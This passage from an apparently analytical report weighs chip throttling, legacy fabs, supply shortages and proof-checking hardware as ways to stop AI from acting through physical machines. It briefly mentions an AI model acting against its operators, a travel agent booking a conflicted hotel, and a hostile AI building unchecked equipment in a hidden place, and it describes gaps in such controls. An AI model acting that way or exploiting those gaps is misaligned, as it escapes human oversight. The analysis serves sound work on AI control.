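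| Connecting to a robot dog and programming it with Opus 4.7 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | At most 48 minutes | Still about a quarter of the faster human team's time |
| Following a stored route or tool path | No model in use | No model in use | None |

Throttling therefore disrupts live control much more than it disrupts advance planning. It could make a robot under live control more dangerous, unless the robot slows down or stops when decisions arrive late.

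Ma and Forzani are mostly concerned with a different problem, an AI model that acts against the interests of the people running it. Slowing such a model fivefold could give its operators time to investigate. But something has to detect the bad behaviour and trigger the limit, and Ma and Forzani leave detection to other researchers. They also assume that attackers cannot alter the circuits inside the chip. Their proposal would probably fall among the mechanisms that Ansari classifies as still needing research and development.

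### When the plan outlasts the model

A limit on accelerators has no effect on a plan that already exists. If Anthropic had cut off access to Opus 4.7 the day after the robot-dog experiment, the 1,045 lines of code would have kept working. Perseverance would have finished its drive even if every accelerator on Earth had stopped after the commands went out.

This objection applies to presses, ovens, mills and any other machine that repeats a job in surroundings that stay much the same. It also applies to small drones with stored controllers, as long as they can measure their position and have a route to follow. For these machines, a chip limit can work only before someone has produced the plan, because the finished plan is a small file that people can copy.

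It applies less well to machines that meet new situations. Claude's route for 10 December was useless for any other stretch of Mars, and no one can write a list of movements for a kitchen they haven't seen. A robot in an unfamiliar place needs a model that can interpret the scene, but some downloadable models already run on a Thor, which is below the main export threshold. The defence is strongest for tasks that need a much larger model throughout.

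### The falling price of planning

Even when a machine needs a large model, the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, a 75 per cent score on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

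At the average rate of decline, a planning job that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year after two years. Estimates vary with the method, and *The Price of Progress* cites earlier ones ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Prices are also an imperfect guide to computing needs, because competition and investors' money can lower them without any change in the chips.

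Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Regulators could still reach some of this hardware, since the fastest gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, score above 4,800 TPP, but enormous numbers of such cards are already in private hands.

Falling prices matter most for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as planning a rover's route or writing software to connect to a particular robot. Once a frontier model can do such a task, a limit on accelerators may prevent others from using AI for it for only a year or two. The limit can remain effective longer for tasks that keep getting harder, such as defeating defences that also improve, because those may always need the newest model. Benchmarks are also weak evidence about unfamiliar physical work,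 where progress could be slower.

### People can plan too

For a single machine, a skilled operator with enough time can replace the AI planner in almost every task described so far, and a human planner needs no chips. People planned rover drives for 28 years before Claude did, and people designed the control systems of the F-8 and the Do 31. A person with a radio transmitter can also steer a drone live, recognising doors and trees that would be hard for a small computer to identify.

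It is much harder to use people in place of a model when the job needs skills they don't have or involves more machines than they can supervise. Eight researchers spent most of a day on work that Opus 4.7 finished in minutes. If each of 24,000 robots needed one operator at all times, running the fleet around the clock would take 72,000 people working eight-hour shifts, before allowing for weekends. Recruiting, training and paying that many operators would be expensive and hard to hide. Someone using a model as the planner would instead need to place a large but ordinary order for accelerators.

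## Who can supply a simple controller?

Hundreds of fabs could make a simple controller because it is so easy to manufacture, and some controllers contain no chips at all. If limits on accelerators leave simple machines untouched, a government might consider restricting the machines' controllers instead, but that would require a small number of suppliers, as accelerators have. Even so, shortages of parts that cost a few dollars or even a few cents made carmakers stop assembly lines in 2021 and again in 2025.

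### A processor with 4,528 transistors

The MOS 6502 is an 8-bit processor from 1975. The Apple II used it, and the Commodore 64 and the first Nintendo console used slightly modified versions. *Multi-project wafers for flexible thin-film electronics by independent foundries* (Çeliker, Dehaene and Myny, 2024) counts 3,510 switching transistors in the original chip and 1,018 that serve as loads, for a total of 4,528. Each transistor's channel, the part that switches the current, was at least 8 micrometres (8,000 nanometres) long. The chip ran at 1 MHz.

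Nvidia's Rubin accelerator, which reached customers in 2026, has 336 billion transistors, according to the company. That is about 74 million times as many as the 6502 has. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that TSMC makes Rubin on a process called 3-nanometre. The "3" doesn't measure any part of the transistor, but Rubin's features are still far smaller than the 6502's.

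A small chip can also survive a dirtier factory. If defects fall at random on a silicon wafer, the share of chips that escape them all is approximately

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of serious defects per unit of area. Suppose an old fab averages one defect per square centimetre. The 6502 measured 5.4 by 5.4 millimetres, or 0.29 square centimetres, so about 75 per cent of the chips would work. Rubin consists of two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, or roughly 8 square centimetres. At the same defect rate, only about one piece in 3,000 would be perfect. Accelerator makers can switch off faulty sections, but they also need a much cleaner process.

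A processor needs memory to control anything, and the 6502 had almost none. A controller can work with much less than the 2 kilobytes of working memory on an Arduino Uno's chip, which take about 98,000 transistors at the usual six per bit. Storing Atmel's 534-byte PID routine in permanent memory would take about 4,300 transistors, at roughly one per bit, and 64 bytes of working memory would take about 3,100. With the 6502 itself, the total is about 12,000. The routine would be longer on a 6502, and the chip would also need input and output circuits, but Rubin would still have millions of times as many transistors.

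### Old fabs and shared production runs

Few fabs can make the most advanced chips, but hundreds run older processes, in the United States, Europe, Japan, Taiwan, China and elsewhere. China alone has roughly a third of the world's capacity for processes of 28 nanometres and older, and an embargo by the United States and its allies would leave that supply untouched.

Not all of these fabs can make every controller. A modern microcontroller keeps its program in flash memory on the same chip, and flash requires extra manufacturing steps that some fabs don't offer. A fab equipped for power transistors can't switch to microcontrollers just by loading a new design. Customers still have many suppliers to choose from, and they can avoid the need for on-chip flash by putting the program on a separate memory chip.

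The customer doesn't need to own a fab either. Many designs can share one production run, which splits the cost of setting it up. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a chip that students at the Technical University of Denmark developed in an introductory course. They submitted it in spring 2026 for manufacture on a 130-nanometre process, and the place in the run cost about €15,000. The year before, students at a French partner institution had sent a design to a different manufacturer for production on a 180-nanometre process.

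Some of these student chips are processors. The University of Würzburg's *Hall of Chips* describes one that two students designed from 6,655 standard cells, which are ready-made blocks of a few transistors each. The processor needs a separate memory chip. A 2026 run organised by Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one chip, includes a 4-bit processor called Nibble and a 16-bit processor.

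A government could restrict this route more easily than the trade in finished chips, because the runs pass through a few companies that know their customers and see their designs. But ready-made chips are cheaper and arrive sooner, so someone who only wants a controller has little reason to design one.

### Processors on plastic

Some factories make processors without silicon wafers by depositing thin-film transistors, the kind that switch the pixels in a flat screen, on a sheet of plastic. Çeliker and colleagues had two companies make the 6502 this way. Pragmatic, a British firm, used a metal oxide as the semiconductor. PanelSemi used a form of silicon, on large plates like those in a display factory.

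The metal-oxide version ran at 71.4 kHz, and 42 per cent of the 104 chips tested worked. The version on display plates reached 454.5 kHz, nearly half the speed of the original, and 89 per cent of 100 samples worked. In a more detailed speed test of 85 chips, only 23 reached the top speed, but all worked at 357.1 kHz. The researchers expect more display companies to open their factories to outside designs, which would add the display industry to the list of possible suppliers.

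However, these processors needed an ordinary silicon chip to supply the clock signal and 64 kilobytes of memory during the tests. *Computing with Printed and Flexible Electronics* (Tahoori, Ozer and colleagues, 2025) describes memory as a general weakness of the technology. It lists 11 flexible processors built since 2004, with between about 2,100 and 133,000 transistors and other devices, and speeds from 40 Hz to 10 MHz. One of the newest, a 32-bit processor called Flex-RV, has about 38,000 devices, runs at 60 kHz and works even when bent around a radius of 3 millimetres.

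Tahoori and colleagues put Flex-RV's cost at under a dollar and say that smaller plants with cheaper, even portable, equipment can make flexible chips. One of them works for Pragmatic, which sells flexible chips, so the cost figure deserves some caution. Delivery is fast for chipmaking. Finished circuits typically take about six weeks, according to *Bespoke Co-processor for Energy-Efficient Health Monitoring on RISC-V-based Flexible Wearables* (2025).

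### Chips from a garage

Home-made chips are much further from a working processor. Sam Zeloof made a chip with six transistors in a garage in 2018, while still at school. *Second IC :)* describes Zeloof's next chip, which has 100 transistors with 10-micrometre features, about the same size as those in Intel's first processor. Zeloof fitted 12 of these chips, with 1,200 transistors in total, on one piece of silicon, but each chip is a simple test grid that can't compute anything.

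Reliability is the obstacle. Of the first 15 chips, Zeloof knew of at least one that worked completely and at least two in which about 80 per cent of the transistors worked. A 6502 needs as many transistors as 45 of these 100-transistor chips, and nearly all of those transistors have to work. If each block of 100 transistors had an independent 50 per cent chance of being perfect, about one 6502 in 40 trillion would be perfect. For nearly two in three to work, 99 per cent of the blocks would have to be perfect.

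An analog controller might be feasible much sooner. Zeloof's six-transistor chip was an amplifier, and an analog PID circuit needs about five amplifiers, including one to calculate the error, for a total of about 30 transistors. Such crude amplifiers would probably drift, but a slow control loop might still work.

Hacker Fab (2024), a project that Zeloof started with two friends at Carnegie Mellon University, aims to make this kind of work repeatable by publishing plans for a fab that costs less than $10,000 and produces chips with 1,000 transistors. Even if it meets that target, the chips will have fewer transistors than a 6502.

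### A processor the size of a tea tray

A builder can also make a processor from separate transistors instead of an integrated circuit. *The MOnSter 6502*, a project by the engineer Eric Schlaepfer and Evil Mad Scientist Laboratories, reproduces the 6502 on a circuit board measuring 12 by 15 inches. It has 3,218 working transistors, and 1,019 resistors in place of the original's load transistors. The project counts fewer switching transistors in the 6502 than Çeliker and colleagues do. The board runs reliably at up to about 50 kHz, a twentieth of the original's speed, and draws up to 10 watts, much of it for the indicator lights. The makers estimate the cost at $2,000 to $4,000.

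The next table shows how often each of these versions of the 6502 could update a PID loop. The rates are based on an assumed 5,000 clock cycles per update. This is almost six times as many as Atmel's routine takes on an AVR chip, because the 6502 has no multiplication instruction and takes at least two cycles for every instruction.

| Version of the 6502 | Transistors | Clock speed | Estimated PID updates per second |
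|---|---|---|---|
| Original silicon chip (1975) | 4,528 | 1 MHz | 200 |
| Flexible, display plates | 12,628 | 454.5 kHz | 90 |
| Flexible, metal oxide | 16,392 | 71.4 kHz | 14 |
| Separate transistors on a board | 3,218, plus 1,019 resistors | 50 kHz | 10 |

All four versions could hold an oven's temperature, but none could run the innermost loop of an electric motor drive or come close to keeping a small drone level.

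The board still depends on the chip industry for its transistors. Some come four to a chip because the type it needs is no longer sold singly. A restriction that covered every transistor would therefore block the board, along with radios, phone chargers and most other electrical goods.

### Air, plastic and relays

Machines can be controlled without semiconductors. Relay panels ran factories for decades, and researchers have recently found other ways to perform the same kind of logic.

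In 2021 Dylan Drotman, Michael Tolley and colleagues at the University of California San Diego built a soft four-legged robot that walks without electronics, using a steady supply of compressed air. Three valves form a ring, and each one lets air through to the next only when the pressure arriving from the previous one is low. Because the number of valves is odd, the ring can never settle, and pulses of pressure travel round it and move the legs in turn. When a fluid-filled bubble at the front of the robot touches a wall, the contact flips another valve and the robot walks the other way.

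This robot has a gait and a reflex, but it can't follow a route or correct its speed. Air has to fill and empty each chamber, so the valves switch far more slowly than a relay. More logic would need more valves and tubes, each of which would add delay and could leak.

In 2024, Jorge Cañada and Luis Fernando Velásquez-García at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported 3D-printed logic gates that contain no semiconductor. The gates use a printed track whose resistance rises sharply when a current heats it, so they have to warm up and cool down to switch. Their features are hundreds of micrometres wide, compared with 8 micrometres for the 6502. The researchers suggested using them for simple jobs such as regulating the speed of a motor. The devices showed no visible deterioration after 4,000 switching cycles. A gate that switched once per stroke in a press making 200 brackets a morning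 would reach 4,000 cycles in 20 mornings. The gates might last much longer than that, but a relay commonly lasts for hundreds of thousands or millions of operations.

Of these three, a factory could depend only on relays for now. The air-powered robot and the printed gates are demonstrations, and both are poor substitutes for a one-dollar microcontroller.

### When cheap parts stopped car factories

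Car factories ran out of simple chips during the pandemic, even though such chips are easy to make, because the fabs were full. Carmakers had cut their orders in early 2020, expecting the pandemic to depress sales, and makers of computers and other electronics took over the capacity. Demand for cars then recovered, and a fire at a Japanese chip plant in March 2021 reduced supply further. That September, the consultancy AlixPartners forecast that the shortage would cut 2021 car production by 7.7 million.

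Many of the missing chips were microcontrollers and other old designs. The US Commerce Department surveyed the industry and found that buyers' typical stock of key chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021. With so little stock, a week's delay could stop a production line.

The second case involved even simpler parts. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes billions of diodes, transistors and other basic components. In September 2025 the Dutch government restricted Wingtech's control of the company on national security grounds. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico in late October. By 2 November the shipments were set to restart, according to *Nexperia's China Chip Shipments Resume Amid US-China Trade Truce* (Chaiyaporn, 2025).

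Counting fabs can make a supply chain look safer than it is. Nexperia had fabs in Germany and Britain, but the shortage came from a bottleneck in packaging and testing. About 70 per cent of the company's shipments went through a single packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

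The truce restarted exports but didn't reunite the company. The Chinese arm could no longer get wafers from the European fabs, and the Dutch headquarters couldn't use the packaging plants in China. The Chinese arm began looking for replacement wafers in the last quarter of 2025. It introduced a new manufacturing process with Chinese partners at the end of March 2026 and reached risk production, the first batches before a process is fully proven, in July and August. Its head told Yicai that its three main product lines would have a complete domestic supply chain by the end of the year, though this is a forecast from one side of the dispute. An established company with waiting customers and its own packaging plant ready took about nine months to get replacement transistors into early production.

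The two halves have continued to move apart (Li, 2026, *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*). By November the Dutch company was suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they had set up a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

Car parts were in short supply again that month, this time partly because of demand from AI. Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) quoted Nexperia's interim chief executive as saying the company was "totally oversubscribed". Suppliers were moving capacity to data-centre products, which earn more, and investment in older manufacturing processes had lagged for years. The head of STMicroelectronics, a large European chipmaker, gave the same warning about foundries and packaging firms.

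### Why carmakers can't just buy another chip

A replacement part has to pass tests before it goes into a car. Under a common standard for automotive chips, one test runs 231 samples from three production batches at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and none may fail. The carmaker then has to check the part in its own equipment, and for brakes or steering it may have to repeat a good deal of safety testing.

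Switching to a different microcontroller also takes software work. Two microcontrollers with the same speed and memory may have different instructions, pins and timers, so engineers have to adapt the program and sometimes the circuit board. This can be quick: Tesla switched to substitute chips in 2021 and rewrote the software within weeks, according to its chief executive, Elon Musk. But Tesla wrote much of its own software, whereas many carmakers buy complete control units and have to wait for the supplier to change them.

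Volume is the other difficulty. A carmaker that builds a million cars a year with 20 of a certain transistor in each needs 20 million a year, all to the same specification and delivered on time. Fabs sell much of their capacity in advance, so a new customer may have to wait for other customers' contracts to end. Building more capacity takes years, and a chipmaker may not want to invest in parts that sell for a few cents. The carmaker also needs every part, because a car without a working brake controller is unfinished.

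### Someone who needs ten

Few of these obstacles apply to a buyer who needs ten controllers. Suppose a $2 microcontroller rises to $200 in a shortage. Ten of them would cost an extra $1,980, which would hardly stop a workshop. A carmaker that needs one for each of a million cars would pay an extra $198 million. The small buyer can also use a different model in every machine, choose one that is much faster than necessary, or skip the 1,000-hour test and accept the risk of a breakdown.

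Suppliers may serve small buyers last. During the chip shortage, Raspberry Pi, the maker of small, cheap computers, gave priority to companies that built its boards into their products, while hobbyists waited months or paid far above the list price. Most hobbyists could have used another board, but projects that depended on a Raspberry Pi had to wait.

Simple controllers can also come from devices already sold. *MCUNet*, a 2020 paper by Ji Lin and colleagues, cites a figure of 250 billion devices based on microcontrollers, or about 30 for every person on Earth. The figure is a rough estimate, and many of those chips are locked to one program or hard to remove, but if only one in a million were reusable, that would leave 250,000. A licensing rule for new chips would not cover them, so simple controllers fail the test that Goodman and Wolcott set for supercomputers, which is that governments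 must be able to control the machines.

Microcontrollers are also easy to stockpile. At $2 each, a million would cost $2 million and fit in a van, and they would still be useful ten years later because the jobs they do hardly change. Accelerators cost far more and lose value quickly as better ones appear.

### Whom a restriction would slow

Most of the damage would fall on companies that mass-produce ordinary goods. A carmaker or appliance company that lost its usual microcontroller might recover in weeks if it had a substitute in stock and controlled its own software. Without those, nine months to a year is a more reasonable guess, based on the experience of Nexperia's Chinese arm. A shortage across the whole industry could last longer.

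Someone building thousands of machines for a harmful purpose would face some of the same problems, because a large order is harder to fill from leftover stock and a mix of chip models makes software harder to maintain. But they wouldn't have to meet automotive standards, and they could design around whatever chip was available. The delay might be a few weeks to a few months, or close to zero if they had stocked up before the restriction began. A state with its own older fabs could replace the supply permanently, after perhaps a year of adjustment if it already made similar chips.

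Restricting simple controllers would delay a workshop that needed only a handful by days at most. It could buy old stock, reuse a controller from another machine or, for a job as simple as a press cycle, wire up relays instead. The delay might be longer if the machine needed a fast 32-bit chip, as a small drone does, but phones, toys and household appliances also contain such chips.

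## Could a checking chip inside each machine close the gap?

A checking chip leaves the machine's cheap controller unchanged but lets power reach the motor or valve only after verifying that the command meets a rule. If every dangerous machine had one, it would matter much less who could buy an accelerator or a microcontroller.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed the most ambitious version of this idea in *Provably Safe Systems*. They observe that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false mathematical statement. If a machine acts only when it receives a valid proof that the action is safe, people don't need to trust or even understand the AI that requested it.

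### Proofs before actions

The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a mathematical proof that it will meet a stated specification. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program. George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s to guarantee modest properties, such as never treating a number as text. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs of much more demanding properties.

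They extend the idea from programs to equipment. Provably compliant hardware would meet a formal specification in the physical world, and their examples range from a lock that opens only with the right key to a plane that can't fly into buildings. Provable contracts would govern what such hardware does. A secure chip would check each proposed action against a formal rule and allow it only with evidence that it complied, which could be a proof or a signature from an authority. Separate contracts would control changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

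They illustrate this with a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Checks could interrupt the plan at many points. Accelerators wouldn't run uncertified programs, and DNA synthesisers (machines that assemble DNA to order) and drones wouldn't operate without a proof of safety. The checks would also back each other up. If three independent checks each failed half the time, all three would fail in only one in eight attempts on average.

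### Powerful hardware and sensitive devices

One of Tegmark and Omohundro's two mandates would require "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware" to make sure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance. Simple controllers do far too little computing to fall under this mandate or under export controls. A relay panel runs no code, so the proof requirement could not apply to it.

The other mandate covers "every sensitive device", such as a DNA synthesiser, a military drone or a machine that makes AI chips. Coverage depends on what the device can do, so a synthesiser would count even if an 8-bit chip ran it. The proposal also calls for proof-carrying code to control critical infrastructure, which would include the generators in a power station.

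The second mandate would close the gap in principle, but the paper gives examples of sensitive devices without a test for recognising them. A hydraulic press, for instance, can crush a hand but isn't among the examples. A list of every machine able to injure someone would cover most of the equipment in a factory, while a short list would leave out machines that become dangerous only in certain combinations. The duty would also fall on makers of machines with motors, of which there are many thousands, rather than on the handful of firms that design accelerators.

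Their order of priority is more practical. It puts nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms first, then accelerators and the factories that make them.

### A press job, from request to release

With a checking chip guarding the valve of a hydraulic press, a job might go like this:

1. The planner describes the job, such as 200 strokes at no more than 50 tonnes each.
2. The chip issues a random number. The approval must include this number, so an old approval can't serve a second time.
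3. The planner obtains evidence that the job meets the rule. This could be a signature from a safety office or a mathematical proof.
4. The chip verifies the evidence. To check a signature, it does a calculation with the signer's public key, which it keeps in permanent memory. To check a proof, it confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted step.
5. If the evidence is valid, the chip lets current reach the valve. The permission ends after 200 strokes.

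*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an accelerator off-switch that also relies on public keys and fresh random numbers. Unlike the chip in the press, which checks a particular job, the off-switch checks a licence to compute.

A careless official can sign a dangerous job, because a signature only identifies who approved it. A proof shows that the job meets the rule in a mathematical model of the press, so it doesn't matter who planned the job, but someone still has to write the rule and the model.

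Stopping must also be safe. If the evidence is missing or late, the chip in the press leaves the valve closed and the ram stays where it is. A drone that lost power would fall, so its rule would have to include a fallback, such as landing. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that secure hardware could erase its own keys when it detects tampering. They acknowledge that an attacker might use this to disable equipment.

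### The cost of a check

Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, because a checker follows only the proof it receives, while a search may have to try a great many. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. A proof with 40 steps and two choices at each step is one of about a trillion possibilities. Splitting it into two independent proofs of 20 steps reduces the total to about 2 million, which is one reason Tegmark and Omohundro thought AI would become good at finding proofs. They also point out that Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a verifier just 300 lines long, and that its running time rises in proportion to the length of the proof.

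A planner on powerful accelerators could therefore search for the proof, and a much smaller computer in the machine could check it. The smaller computer might still need more memory than a simple controller has, because a useful proof could refer to a large library of earlier theorems. The Arduino Uno's chip, for example, has 2 kilobytes of working memory. But a machine that repeats the same job could check the proof once and store the result, much as Tegmark and Omohundro suggest for software.

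The computing needed to check signatures is easier to estimate because researchers have timed it on 8-bit chips. In *NaCl on 8-Bit AVR Microcontrollers*, Hutter and Schwabe (2013) verified a signature of the widely used Ed25519 type in 32,634,713 clock cycles, or about two seconds at 16 MHz. A newer type, BLISS, uses mathematics that quantum computers are not expected to break. *High-Performance Ideal Lattice-Based Cryptography on 8-Bit AVR Microcontrollers* reports verifying a BLISS signature in 86 milliseconds on a faster 8-bit chip. Authentication takes even less computing if both sides share a secret key. Hutter and Schwabe's software does this in 195 cycles per byte, plus some fixed work for each message.

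| Task on an 8-bit chip | Clock cycles | Time at 16 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| One update of Atmel's PID routine | 877 | 0.05 milliseconds |
| Authenticating a 32-byte command with a shared key | About 6,200, plus fixed work | 0.4 milliseconds or more |
| Verifying a BLISS signature | Up to about 2.8 million | Up to 0.17 seconds |
| Verifying an Ed25519 signature | 32.6 million | 2 seconds |

The BLISS figures assume that the faster chip ran at its maximum speed of 32 MHz.

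Checking an Ed25519 signature takes as many cycles as 37,000 PID updates, so checking a simple machine's commands can take far more computing than controlling it. An 8-bit chip couldn't verify a signature at every update, but it could easily verify one before a job that lasts all morning. Checks that use shared keys are fast enough for individual commands, but each machine then contains a secret that has to be protected.

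A dedicated circuit is faster. According to Ansari, Petrie's design needs fewer than 40,000 transistors per block. That is almost nine times as many as the whole 6502 processor has, but less than half the number in the Arduino chip's working memory alone. Bank cards already contain secure chips that handle signatures, and similar parts for industrial equipment cost about a dollar. Neither the computing required nor the price of silicon is much of an obstacle to fitting a checking chip.

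Issuing the approvals could cost much more. A factory with 100 machines that each start ten jobs a day would need 1,000 signatures a day. An office that examined each job for five minutes would need about ten people to do the 83 hours of daily work. If a server signed every request automatically, the signatures would show only that the jobs had come through the factory's own system.

### No other way to act

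The check makes a difference only if the machine can't act without it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) states this condition formally for AI agents that use software services. In its main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip on a €2,000 budget. The agent must attach a proof to every action, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof and then carries out the action itself. When the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, it can't prove that the booking meets the contract, so the Airlock rejects the booking without needing to detect the conflict of interest.

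The Airlock also decides what the agent has to prove. Let C be the rule, and let D list every state s′ that could follow from state s during action a, according to a model. In simplified form, the agent must prove that

C(s′) holds whenever D(a, s, s′), for every state s that fits the current readings

A press might have a rule that its oil pressure must stay at or below 200 bar. Suppose a sensor reads 180 bar, give or take 2, and the requested action can add at most 15. The worst case is 182 + 15 = 197 bar, so the chip allows the action.

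However, the pressure can change while the chip is checking the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues deal with this by requiring the proof to remain valid for a stated number of control cycles. If the pressure can drift upwards by 1 bar per cycle, the approval lasts three cycles, because a fourth could bring the total to 201 bar. With 10-millisecond cycles, the chip must finish the check within 30 milliseconds or the approval expires.

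The rule provably holds at every moment for any agent, even a malicious one, as long as certain assumptions are true. The model must cover everything an action could do, and the recorded readings must match the world. The agent must also be able to affect the system only through requests to the Airlock. In software, the operator can arrange this by running the agent in a closed environment and keeping the passwords outside it. The guarantee then depends on the quality of that environment.

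The owner of a workshop machine has access to all of it. An accelerator might still meet the condition, because Petrie would scatter the licence checks among the circuits that do the computing, and making the same chip without them would take an advanced fab. A press, by contrast, has an ordinary pump, valve and cylinder that work with many kinds of controller. A manufacturer can fit a check to the press it sells, perhaps because a law requires one, but the press can work without it.

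A drone maker could put the check on the same chip as the program that keeps the drone level, so that the drone couldn't fly without that chip. This would protect the check only if that program were hard to replace, which is no longer the case for small drones.

The condition is easiest to meet where an institution controls both the building and the machine. A nuclear weapons site or a high-security laboratory has guards and inspectors who would probably notice a change to the equipment. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's decision to begin with such places, but it gives little reason to think a machine in a private garage would meet the condition.

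### A valid proof and a worn brake

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published a criticism of proof-based safety. His main objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical model, which may not match the real world.

Suppose a press has a light curtain 30 centimetres in front of the tool, and the ram stops when something breaks a beam. Designers often assume that a hand moves at up to 2 metres a second. If the press takes 0.1 seconds to stop, the hand can travel 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres in that time, which proves that it can't reach the tool before the ram stops. If the brake wears until the press takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the hand can travel 0.4 metres and the operator could lose a finger, even though the original proof contains no mathematical mistake.

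Dickson gives the example of the landing system that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal methods to rule out certain design errors in its electronics. They could not prove that the landing would succeed, because it also depended on the parachute, the weather and every transistor working. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software causes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of it.

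Biology is harder to model than a press. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by a larger group of researchers, generalises the proposal to any system with three parts: a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks one against the other. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. In one example, a DNA synthesiser makes a sequence only after a proof that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. Dickson replied that such a proof would require predicting what a new virus does in a human body over several years. For comparison, a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

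Omohundro answered that the synthesiser wouldn't have to make that prediction. It could require a signature from a government body or research committee that had judged the sequence safe, and the proof would show that the hardware won't work without one. This proposal is much more practical, but it loses some of the original appeal because people again have to judge what is dangerous, and the machine only enforces their decision.

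Omohundro's engineering example was the world's 5 million bridges, which rarely fall down. Engineers design them using tested rules and tables of material strengths. A computer could check that a new design follows those rules, so buyers wouldn't have to rely on the designer's word. Another participant in the debate objected that the rules assume an honest designer, and that someone who wanted a bridge to fail could look for a weakness the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that today's rules weren't strong enough to prevent this, and argued that this was a reason to develop better ones.

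Aviation offers some evidence for a middle position. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues formally verified part of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions and tells them whether to climb or descend. Their model assumed that the aircraft would respond correctly and had no mechanical faults. Within those limits, the work found cases that needed further study. A proof about a press could be similarly useful, especially if technicians regularly measured how long the press took to stop.

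Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a machine matched the one described in the proof. It might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden change, and finding out could mean taking it apart. Omohundro answered that secure records could follow each component through manufacture and maintenance. That might work for a new machine from a cooperative supplier, but a machine assembled from second-hand parts would have no such records.

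### Equipment without the check

In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) describe how the world might move from today's equipment to secure equipment. They expected AI to make it cheap to rewrite software with proofs, but thought replacing insecure hardware would be "a much larger project". Their 14 suggested projects include a formal model of mechanical engineering, sensors that reveal tampering, and small demonstration networks. They advise preparing detailed plans for the aftermath of a serious AI attack, when governments might suddenly be willing to pay.

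In their hopeful scenario, AI would start producing proven replacements for insecure software in 2025, and software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. Proof-finding has advanced about as fast as they hoped, but vulnerabilities are still common.

Progress on physical equipment appears to be slower. One of the 14 projects is to design a mechanical lock and prove that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that no verified design, with at least three matching locks, would exist by the end of 2026. The supporter later estimated the chance of meeting that deadline at less than 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. A lock has a handful of moving parts and one simple rule, so it should be far easier to verify than a drone.

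Even a successful design would take a long time to reach most machines. Industrial machines often last 20 years. If their ages are evenly spread, about 5 per cent wear out each year. If every new machine had a checking chip from the start of 2027, three quarters of the machines in use five years later would still lack one.

Omohundro acknowledged this problem in the exchange with Dickson. Older systems would be vulnerable during the transition, he said, and society probably wouldn't replace things like power grid controllers until a disaster forced it to. When someone suggested that a hostile AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place, Omohundro called the issue "potentially huge". One possible answer was a network of sensors that would reveal only evidence of forbidden activity, but Omohundro didn't yet understand how that would work.

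The proposal's supporters discuss equipment without the check mostly as something to replace or detect. They have no way to make the check apply to a machine that someone builds without it. Ciliberto and colleagues don't address this problem, because their guarantees assume the agent is already isolated.

### Switches, springs and bolts

Much simpler devices have blocked dangerous actions for over a century. The guard interlock on a press, for example, is a switch that cuts the current to the valve. It works equally well whether the command comes from a foreman, a faulty program or an AI model, because it doesn't process the command. It also has no software for a remote attacker to change.

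Good interlocks are designed to fail safely. On a press, the valve needs current to open, so a broken wire or a power cut stops the machine. In some guard switches, the guard forces the contacts apart even if they have stuck together. Designers also put two relays in series, so that either one can cut the power. If each relay has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking shut in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both stick that year is 1 in a million. A shared cause, such as overheating, raises that chance, so many presses test the relays before each cycle.

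An overspeed trip protects a steam turbine, which can tear itself apart if it spins too fast. The classic version is a bolt inside the shaft, with its weight slightly off centre and a spring holding it in. The outward force on the bolt is

F = m × r × ω²

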